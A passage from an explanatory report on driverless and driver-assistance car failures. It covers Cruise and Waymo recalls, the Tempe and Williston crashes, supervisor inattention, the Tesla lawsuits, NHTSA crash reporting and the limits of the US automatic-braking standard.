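This was almost the reverse of the error in Tempe. Uber's software discarded positions it had measured, while Cruise's software relied too much on a section it could no longer detect and too little on the braking rear section in front of the car. Keeping track of hidden objects is generally useful, for instance when a child walks behind a parked van, but the software has to lower its confidence in their estimated positions over time and favor current sensor data when the two conflict.

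Cruise had introduced the error in a software update on January 12, 2023, and removed it in another on March 25, two days after the collision. The recall covered 300 vehicles. Cruise reported no other collision from the same cause, but its driverless cars ran for only seven more months.

Waymo's cars also made a prediction error in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck in a central turning lane was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

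Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes both collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. The report does not give the predicted path, but the software may well have predicted that the pickup would move in behind the tow truck, as towed vehicles usually do, and leave the lane clear. Uber's software had likewise predicted Elaine Herzberg's path from how vehicles and bicycles usually move in a lane.

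The second collision matters more than its minor damage suggests, because cars with the same software are likely to repeat a mistake every time they meet the same situation. If one human driver misjudges an odd-looking tow, the next may well get it right. But one update can correct all the cars, and Waymo updated the 444 affected vehicles between December 20 and January 12. It called such encounters "exceptionally rare", so a long period without another collision would be weak evidence that the update worked.

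### Poles, gates and chains

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. The poles there stood at road level instead of behind a kerb. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) records damage to the car but no injuries.

The update corrected an error in which the software "assigns a low damage score" to the pole, according to The Robot Report. The software had therefore detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it, so this was mainly a failure to act. In the braking rule *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*), a low value for the harm *H* raises the probability at which the car responds. If *H* is set to only a quarter of *C*, the harm of a needless stop, the car does not brake until *p* exceeds 80%. Waymo has not published its rule, but any software that weighs harms in this way would make a similar mistake if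 it set *H* too low.

Waymo also added the hard edge of the roadway to its map of the alley. The recall covered 672 vehicles, and NHTSA (2024) recorded that Waymo had repaired all of them by June 6, 16 days after the collision.

Waymo's driverless taxis have also hit gates and chains. NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in May 2024 after 22 reports, 17 of them about crashes, including some with gates, chains or parked vehicles (Fortune, 2024). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. The recall covers 1,212 vehicles. The report gives two kinds of cause, "the manner in which the object was detected" and the way the software responded to the detection, but does not give the number of collisions for each.

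A chain is hard to detect because it is thin. If a lidar's rows of laser pulses are 0.1 degrees apart, the gap between rows is about 9 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres, so a chain 1 centimetre thick can hang between two rows. At 10 metres the gap is less than 2 centimetres, but by then the car may have little room left to stop.

Occupancy detection can fail here too, because most pulses pass above or below the chain. Suppose a reflection multiplies the odds that a cell is occupied by 2.5, and a pulse that passes through halves them. One hit and nine misses would then turn even odds into about 0.005 to 1, and the software would classify the cell as almost certainly empty. Developers can reduce this problem with smaller cells or a detector trained on images of chains.

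Waymo released its update on November 7, 2024, and had installed it in every car by December 26. It said the new version "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions. The last collision in the report happened on December 11, during the rollout. Before then, they had occurred about once every six weeks. At that rate, about three more would have happened between the end of the rollout and May 12, 2025, when the report was filed, but it lists none. If the list is complete, there was only about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions at the old rate, so the update probably helped.

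### Closed roads and police officers

Waymo's 2026 recalls mostly concern temporary changes to the road. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that in June the company recalled almost 4,000 vehicles whose software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April in which its cars "did not recognize" ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and drove past them into construction zones. This wording suggests a perception failure, though one involving signs rather than people or vehicles.

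Five months later, Waymo recalled its cars again because they could enter closed freeway lanes. California had barred the cars from freeways only days before (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that three Waymo cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the problem and was still working on a remedy. The second recall suggests that Waymo's earlier work had not solved the general problem of closed roads, though the two recalls may have different technical causes.

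In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reported that the other November recall covered 4,488 vehicles and was issued because Waymo's cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Unlike with most pedestrians, the car has to interpret a traffic officer's gestures as well as avoid the officer. The report does not show whether the software misread the signals or recognised them but drove on anyway, so this cannot yet count as a documented perception failure.

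The clearest reason to doubt a Waymo fix comes from a case in which perception is not the stated cause. Waymo's cars had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing, and the company said it had fully installed a correction by November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents had happened after November 17, 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

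### Crash rates compared with human drivers

A list of failures cannot show whether driverless taxis are more dangerous than human drivers, who also hit pedestrians, poles and buses. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) quotes Waymo's claim of over 90% fewer collisions than humans. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety products at the ride-hailing company Lyft, accept that driverless cars crash less.

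The basic calculation behind such a comparison is:

reduction = 1 − (fleet's crashes per mile ÷ human drivers' crashes per mile)

If a fleet has 60 crashes in 100 million miles and human drivers have 600 over the same distance, the fleet's crash rate is 90% lower. But the two rates are hard to compare fairly. Human drivers often do not report minor crashes, while companies must report many of theirs to NHTSA. If official records included only 300 of the 600 human crashes, the fleet's rate would appear only 80% lower. The comparison can also exaggerate the fleet's advantage if it drives on safer roads. If human drivers would have had only 300 crashes on those roads, the true reduction would be 80%, but a comparison with all roads would still show 90%.

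Crash counts also reveal little about who or what caused the crashes. In July 2026, a driver making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo car. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* shows that Waymo reported this as a crash with a serious injury. A fair comparison can include such crashes as long as the figures for human drivers also include crashes in which the driver was blameless.

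Researchers also depend heavily on what companies report. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA on the San Francisco crash omitted the dragging. Researchers using those reports would still have counted the crash correctly, but could have badly misjudged its cause and severity.

The 90% figure, as Yarin and Anand quote it, does not separate pedestrians and cyclists from other road users. Like a detector's average score, the total can obscure poor results for a rare group. A fleet with 90% fewer crashes than human drivers could still hit people pushing bicycles twice as often as human drivers do.

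Serious crashes with pedestrians are so rare that even a large fleet needs years to measure how often it causes them. If human drivers killed one pedestrian every 500 million miles on comparable roads, an equally dangerous fleet would have an 82% chance of killing no pedestrians in its first 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 1.5 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show, with 95% confidence, that its pedestrian death rate was lower than that of human drivers. Developers can learn sooner from injuries and near misses, but these do not always have the same causes as deaths.

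Yarin and Anand's main criticism is that a ride can go badly wrong without a crash. They are concerned with the safety of passengers and people nearby, but crash rates can also miss perception failures. Waymo reported no collisions when its cars passed stopped school buses or entered closed freeway lanes, so neither problem would have raised its crash rate.

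## The human supervisor and legal responsibility

Tesla and Uber both knew that their systems would sometimes fail to recognise a hazard, and relied on a person in the driver's seat to intervene when they did. In the Williston and Tempe crashes, that person was not watching the road. The official findings and court cases that followed deal more with the supervisors and the companies' reliance on them than with the perception software.

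### What the two cars recorded

The Williston Tesla monitored its driver's attention by measuring torque, or turning force, on the steering wheel. The weight of a resting hand was enough to register. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. According to the NTSB, the car displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and went on to sound a chime six times. It never sounded the second, louder chime, so the driver seems to have touched the wheel just long enough to stop each warning.

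Torque on the steering wheel is weak evidence of where a driver is looking. Someone can watch the road with both hands in their lap, or hold the wheel while reading. The driver's failure to react to a truck he could have seen for several seconds is a clearer sign of inattention. His last recorded action was to set the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact. Investigators found no sign that he was using an electronic device, but damage to his phone and one laptop left the examination inconclusive. The NTSB never established why he was not paying attention.

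In Tempe, a camera inside the Volvo filmed the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. The NTSB analysed the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads and found that she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of N. Mill Avenue. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her then.

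The operator last looked down 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Elaine Herzberg, and looked up about 1 second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The Volvo was coming out of a curve, where drivers rarely look beyond their own lane, so the board also considered a driver who could notice Herzberg only once the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. It gave that driver 1.9 seconds to start braking.

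This estimate looks too cautious. The board seems to have subtracted the time the car needed to stop, about 2 seconds, from the time left before impact. But a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. At the 9.0 m/s² deceleration Tempe police calculated for the Volvo, with a short delay while the brakes build up force, the operator could have started braking about 1.3 seconds before impact and still stopped. That leaves 2.6 seconds after the curve to react. Exponent allowed 2 to 3 seconds for an ordinary driver to react to a surprise at night in the Cruise crash, and an operator whose foot was already above the brake should have been quicker.

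### How Uber oversaw its operators

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. But the lone operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice if they used a phone.

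Uber banned operators from using phones in the cars and could have used its cameras to enforce the ban. But its supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. Because its supervisors watched so few recordings, Uber had reason to suspect that there were many more violations.

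Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Company policy required drug tests before hiring, at random and after a crash, but Vasquez had never taken one, even after the crash. The NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor, but treated the missing tests as a sign that Uber did not enforce its own rules.

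### Why the NTSB put supervision first

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It found that Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

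The board attributed the Williston crash to both the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's design contributed because it "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task".

Neither statement of probable cause mentions the perception error. The NTSB regarded both errors as normal for such systems, so it concentrated on why nobody had caught them. It examined the companies as well as the people in the cars, and it did not clear either manufacturer.

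The NTSB does not assign blame when it determines a probable cause, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### Why people watch reliable automation poorly

People monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails, a tendency psychologists call automation complacency. They also detect a smaller share of its failures. The NTSB cites evidence of automation complacency from simulated industrial control, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. The board concluded that people are "very poor" at watching automation for failures.

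A hypothetical example shows how this affects a safety case. Suppose an early version of a driving system needs its supervisor to intervene once every 100 miles, and the supervisor misses 2% of those moments. A better version needs intervention once every 10,000 miles, but its supervisor has grown used to nothing happening and misses half of them.

| | Failures in a million miles | Missed by the supervisor | Uncorrected failures |
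| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early version | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| Better version | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Better version, if the supervisor stayed as alert | 100 | 2% | 2 |

The better version fails a hundred times less often but is only four times safer, because its supervisors are less alert. A company that assumed they would stay as alert as before would expect two uncorrected failures but have 50.

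This research mostly concerns people whose attention drifts while they are supposed to be watching, so it applies less well to someone who chooses to play a television show. The NTSB called Vasquez's longest look away "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction", yet also described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Both descriptions can be true, because months of mostly uneventful driving can make a phone seem harmless. The distinction mattered little for Uber, which had to expect both kinds of inattention and could have checked for both with the same camera.

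### Tesla's shorter warnings and Uber's new rules

Tesla changed Autopilot's warnings in version 8 of its software, released in September 2016. The table compares how long a driver could keep their hands off the wheel before the first warning. The Tesla figures are for speeds above 45 mph. The table also includes a United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems that was due to take effect in 2018.

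| System or rule | Time to first warning | Distance travelled at 74 mph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Williston car | 1 to 5 minutes | 1.2 to 6.2 miles |
| Version 8 | 2 to 3 minutes | 2.5 to 3.7 miles |
| United Nations rule | 15 seconds | 0.3 miles |

Version 8 shortened the longest intervals, but two minutes is still far longer than the roughly ten seconds in which the Williston driver could have seen the truck. Even the United Nations limit would not have helped in Delray Beach, where the NTSB found that the driver switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash and that the car did not detect his hands for nearly eight seconds before impact. A timer can discourage long periods of inattention, but it cannot ensure that the driver is watching the road when a hazard appears.

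Tesla also added a lockout that would switch off Autosteer after three warnings on one trip. The NTSB report describes the lockout in one place as lasting an hour or until the driver restarted the car, and in another as lasting for the rest of the trip. The Williston driver received seven warnings, so under either rule he would probably have lost Autosteer before he reached the truck, unless the threat of a lockout had changed his behaviour.

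Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB, thought Tesla had given too little thought to how people behave. He wrote in a statement attached to the report that few owners read the manual and that the name "Autopilot" could lead the public to think they need not stay attentive. He also objected to the last step in the warning sequence, in which the car stops in its lane if the driver never responds, because a stationary car on a fast road is a serious hazard. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, joined the statement.

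When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and made the one in the driver's seat responsible only for watching the road and taking over. It limited time in that seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber also set up a safety department independent of the engineers and let any employee ask for testing to stop.

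The chime might have helped in Tempe. If it had sounded after three seconds, Vasquez would have heard it about three seconds before impact, leaving her only 1.7 seconds to start braking in time to stop. The reports to supervisors would probably have mattered more, because she had looked away for far longer on the same road earlier that evening.

### The 2023 Autopilot recall

NHTSA opened a new investigation of Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas using it had crashed into stationary emergency vehicles. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in 2022. It reviewed 956 crashes and found 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. It also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

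In December 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autosteer. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but issued a software update. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention when Autosteer was used off freeways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. The remedy therefore targeted the driver's supervision and did not require Tesla to improve the software's detection of trailers or emergency vehicles.

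NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024 and immediately opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Cars with the update had continued to crash. The agency was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The query was still open in 2025.

### The criminal cases over Tempe

The criminal investigation of Uber ended in March 2019. Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County, had taken the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had a conflict of interest. She found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but recommended an expert analysis of what the operator would or should have seen that night. This shifted the focus of the remaining investigation from what the car detected to what the operator could see.

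A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because of the plea, no trial jury heard evidence about the changing labels or the suppressed braking, or decided how far they reduced her responsibility. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no civil trial examined the software either.

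### The civil cases against Tesla

The estate of Jeremy Banner, the driver who died in Delray Beach, sued Tesla and accused it of overstating what Autopilot could do. EVMagz reported that a Florida appeals court in 2025 overturned a ruling that would have let a jury consider punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The decision concerned only punitive damages and did not settle whether Autopilot should have detected the trailer.

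*Benavides v. Tesla* went to a jury. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal, and hit an SUV parked off the road. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was pressing the accelerator at the time.

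McGee's history with the car made the case harder for Tesla. By 2019, a driver who ignored the audible warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla argued that this opinion was too speculative, but the court let the jury hear it.

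Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. Fortune (2025) reported that she allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages because a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life". The plaintiffs offered to settle for $60 million, and Tesla refused.

In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that McGee had admitted he was wrong to be distracted and had settled separately with the plaintiffs, while Tesla maintained that its technology had nothing to do with the crash.

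The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Only the last directly concerns how the car responded to an object ahead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, says that the jury accepted the plaintiffs' argument. But a jury could find a car defective because it lacked a driver-facing camera without deciding whether its forward cameras had failed, so the verdict is poor evidence about perception.

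Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit is based only on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, it would be about $130 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

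### Who should answer for a lapse

Tesla's supporters argue that a driver who knows he must watch the road is responsible if he does not. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out that McGee was steering and accelerating himself, and claims that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It says that the danger of distracted driving is too obvious to need a warning, and that manufacturers will leave out useful safety features if including one exposes them to lawsuits for lacking others. It also argues that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false alarms and could lead to rear-end crashes.

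The point about false alarms is sound, since needless braking has hurt people. But it does not apply to a driver-facing camera or a limit on where Autopilot works, because neither makes the car brake. The Chamber is right that such features were not standard in 2019, but they were feasible. According to the NTSB, the 2018 Cadillac CT6 already used an infrared camera to track the driver's head.

The claim that no other car would have prevented the crash is harder to answer, because a driver pressing the accelerator can crash any car. The plaintiffs' case depended on what McGee would have done without Autopilot. They said he relied on it to slow or stop for objects in his way. If the car had refused to engage Autopilot on that road, he might have waited to look for his phone. Nobody can prove that he would have, but it is a reasonable question for a jury.

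Critics argue that a company should not rely on drivers' attention as a safeguard when it can predict that their attention will fail. Their argument is strongest when the company has already seen drivers' attention fail. By April 2019, Tesla had known about the Williston crash for almost three years, and McGee's car had repeatedly locked him out of Autopilot. Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones and owned the recordings that would have shown Vasquez doing the same.

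These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a driver's negligence does not excuse a manufacturer that could foresee it and cheaply guard against it. The jury in *Benavides* held both the driver and Tesla responsible. A lawyer for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, objects in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) to punishing Tesla when the jury found McGee "primarily responsible". But punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved, which its share of the responsibility does not show.

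The legal outcomes do not match how much control each company had over its supervisor. Tesla sold McGee a car and could influence him only through its design and warnings. Uber hired Vasquez, trained her, set her hours and filmed her at work, yet only she was convicted of a crime for the crash. This is partly because a civil jury can divide responsibility by percentages, while the criminal case against Vasquez could determine only her guilt.

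## Investigations, crash reporting and safety tests

A court can rule on a perception failure only after it has hurt someone, but regulators can act sooner by restricting where a system works, collecting reports of smaller crashes or testing cars on a track. The American rules mostly would not have caught the failures at Williston and Tempe, which are a fair test of them.

### Keeping Autopilot off roads with cross traffic

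In 2017, the NTSB asked Tesla and other manufacturers to limit their Level 2 systems to the conditions they had designed them for (recommendation H-17-41). Autopilot worked on roads with cross traffic, although Tesla had not designed it for them. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, Sumwalt (2019) told a Senate committee that five manufacturers had described the steps they were taking. Tesla answered that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them.

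Following the recommendation would have kept Autopilot off a road where trailers cross, and off the roads of the later crashes in Delray Beach and Key Largo, though it would not have helped the Tesla detect a trailer. The drivers might still have been inattentive, but they would have had to steer, and few people look away for long if their car drifts out of its lane when they do. Sumwalt said that cars with Level 2 systems could already identify the type of road they were on, so the change required no advance in perception.

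The board also asked NHTSA to develop a way of verifying that manufacturers set such limits (H-17-38). NHTSA replied that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method" and would act if it found a defect trend or a system that did not perform as designed. That policy is a weak safeguard against this kind of crash, because NHTSA had concluded that the Williston Tesla did perform as designed. As of November 2019, the board rated the reply "Open—Unacceptable Response". Tesla's recall 23V-838 later added checks on drivers who used Autosteer off freeways, but still let them use it there.

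### Safety plans for test cars

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require every developer to submit a safety self-assessment before testing an automated driving system on public roads (H-19-47). It also asked the agency to judge whether each developer's plan had adequate safeguards, including monitoring of the operator (H-19-48). NHTSA's guidance already listed 12 subjects for such reports, including how the car detects and responds to objects, but writing one was voluntary.

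NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to improve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to classify this response as acceptable.

NHTSA had a point about perception. Sumwalt himself acknowledged that a "vision test" for automated cars would be hard to devise. Uber could truthfully have written that its software classified and tracked other road users, without mentioning that the software discarded an object's history each time it changed the object's label. A reviewer would have found the error only by asking what happened when a label changed.

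The argument is much weaker when applied to the human supervisor. Even without an agreed measure of perception, a reviewer could have found that Uber had no formal safety plan, put one person in each car and rarely watched the recordings of its operators. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, so a mandatory review might have prevented the crash even if nobody had noticed the software error.

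The board sent similar recommendations to Arizona and to the association of state motor-vehicle administrators. It wanted states to require a plan for managing risk and inattention, and to have experts evaluate the plan before granting a permit. According to Sumwalt, 21 states had no rules for testing automated cars in 2019. Arizona was among the 29 that had rules, but it had no safety-focused process for approving applications.

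### Crash reports since 2021

NHTSA began to collect crash reports under its Standing General Order of June 2021, which requires manufacturers and developers to report certain crashes. For Level 2 systems, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), a company must report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and either someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. The requirements for automated driving systems also cover less serious crashes.

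NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. A tow alone no longer made a Level 2 crash reportable, and companies got five days instead of one to file their first report of a serious crash. In May 2026, the agency sent the reporting requirements to the White House budget office for review. According to Senator Markey's office (2026), the agency's notice described the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not a means of comparing companies.

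Both the Williston and the Tempe crash would have been reportable. But crash reports can give early warning only if the same weakness causes less serious crashes first. That seems to have happened with Avride, a developer of automated cars. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Some of the cars had failed to slow for stopped vehicles or had hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The worst reported injury was minor. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026, and in August Avride recalled 223 vehicles for unsafe lane changes and merging. Avride said that its incidents per mile had steadily fallen.

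Uber's earlier crashes would have been less revealing, because in most of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The error in path prediction could have appeared many times without a collision, whenever the software predicted a jaywalker would stand still and the operator braked or the person got across in time. The order does not cover such events. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require reports of some incidents without a crash, including those involving pedestrians and cyclists. Of the changes they proposed, this would have been the most useful before Tempe, although companies would need a precise definition of "near miss" to report consistently.

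The reports also don't include how far the cars have driven. Lambert writes that Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, and that its systems have probably driven more miles than any other manufacturer's. If one company reported 850 crashes in 8.5 billion miles and another reported 150 in one billion, the first would account for 85% of the reports but have the lower crash rate, at 0.1 per million miles compared with 0.15.

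Companies also differ in how much they know about their crashes. A manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit data learns of many crashes that another would hear about only from a complaint. But Senator Markey's office points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, as has reportedly happened in several fatal Tesla crashes. Tesla may therefore report a larger share of its minor crashes than its competitors do, but miss some of its most severe ones.

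### Tesla's redactions

Lambert found that Tesla had redacted the description of the crash in 99.9% of its crash reports. Tesla also routinely redacts the software version and whether the car was on a road within the system's approved operating area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions.

Tesla says it redacts these fields because they contain confidential business information. The claim is plausible for software versions, since a competitor could compare the crashes of one version with those of the next, and a federal judge has accepted it in that case. It is harder to see what a competitor would gain from learning that a car on Autopilot hit the side of a truck, and other manufacturers publish such descriptions. NHTSA can still look for patterns in the full reports, but the redactions stop outside researchers from recognising any that the agency has overlooked.

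In two fatal crashes in October 2025, one in Florida and the other in Arizona, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with a driver-assistance system on had stopped in a live freeway lane, and other vehicles hit it from behind. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted its account of both. Without those details, the public reports do not show whether the software braked for an obstacle that was not there, the driver became incapacitated and ignored the warnings, or something else happened.

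Electrek found the two crashes by matching the fields that Tesla leaves visible, such as the city, the car's speed and the time, with local news of fatal accidents. The method works best for deaths, because newspapers cover them. A crash that only injures the driver, such as when a Tesla brakes too late for a crossing truck, may never appear in the news.

### What the US braking standard tests

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, will be the first US standard to require automatic emergency braking (AEB) that can avoid both vehicles and pedestrians. Nearly all new vehicles in the United States already have some form of AEB. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to install AEB in vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. But the pledge covers only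 low speeds, and according to the rule in the Federal Register, the vast majority of deaths happen in crashes above 25 mph.

In the tests with vehicles, the car approaches a dummy car that is stationary, moving slowly or braking. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) defines this "lead vehicle" as one facing the same direction in the same lane, so the test car always approaches it from behind, the view on which Mobileye had trained the chip in the Williston Tesla. The highest speed in these tests without any braking by the driver is 50 mph, compared with the Tesla's 74 mph.

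The standard does not cover crossing traffic, though there was a safety case for including it. In 2019, the United States had 6,087 fatal crashes in which vehicles collided at an angle, as they often do at intersections, compared with 2,363 fatal rear-end crashes, which the standard does cover.

The tests for false alarms also don't address the radar problem that may have contributed at Williston. The car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard. The rules forbid testing under signs, bridges or other overhead structures, which led designers to ignore stationary radar reflections. A car could therefore pass every test even if it ignored trailers, as Musk described, or braked for every bridge.

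The pedestrian tests are more demanding. NHTSA ran them on six cars in 2023, and the table shows how many of the six avoided the dummy at the highest speed for each test. A dash means the standard has no such test.

| Pedestrian dummy | Car's highest speed (mph) | Daylight | Night, low beams | Night, high beams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult crossing from the right, at the car's centre | 37 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
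| Adult crossing from the right, nearer the car's edge | 37 | 3 | – | – |
| Adult running from the left | 37 | 4 | – | – |
| Child coming out from behind parked cars | 31 | 3 | – | – |
| Adult standing in the road | 34 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Adult walking along the road | 40 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Only the Toyota Corolla Hybrid avoided the dummy at every speed in every test. The night tests are particularly useful because 77% of pedestrian deaths in the US happen in the dark.

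Elaine Herzberg was crossing from the left at night, a combination that the standard does not test. It is probably harder than crossing from the right because, in countries that drive on the right, low beams point lower on the left to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers. The Volvo was doing about 44 mph. The standard requires AEB to brake for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, but for crossing pedestrians it tests whether the car avoids a collision only up to 37 mph. Stopping from 45 mph takes nearly 50% more distance than stopping from 37 mph.

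The dummy has no bicycle, and the standard does not test for cyclists either. Before NHTSA issued the rule, Consumer Reports (2023) asked it to cover crashes with bicyclists. In Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023), Ken McLeod, policy director of the League of American Bicyclists, welcomed the rule but called it "another example" of leaving cyclists out of vehicle safety testing.

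Even a car that passed could have its automatic emergency braking (AEB) switched off. The standard lets a manufacturer deactivate AEB while another system in the car would interfere with it. Uber gave interference between radars as one of its reasons for switching off AEB in the Tempe Volvo.

The standard also does not cover poor visibility. NHTSA will not test in fog or smoke, or while the car is heading towards a low sun. A car must warn its driver when something blocks a sensor, but the agency explained that this warning covers the vehicle's condition, not its surroundings. NHTSA suspects in EA26002 that Tesla's software failed to detect glare, but software with that fault could still meet the requirement.

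### The proposed delay

The standard is due to apply to large manufacturers from September 1, 2029. In a November 2024 technical amendment, NHTSA clarified the warning signals and corrected the child pedestrian test but rejected the other changes petitioners requested, according to the Federal Register. An industry challenge has been on hold in a federal appeals court while NHTSA prepared further changes, according to Harris and colleagues.

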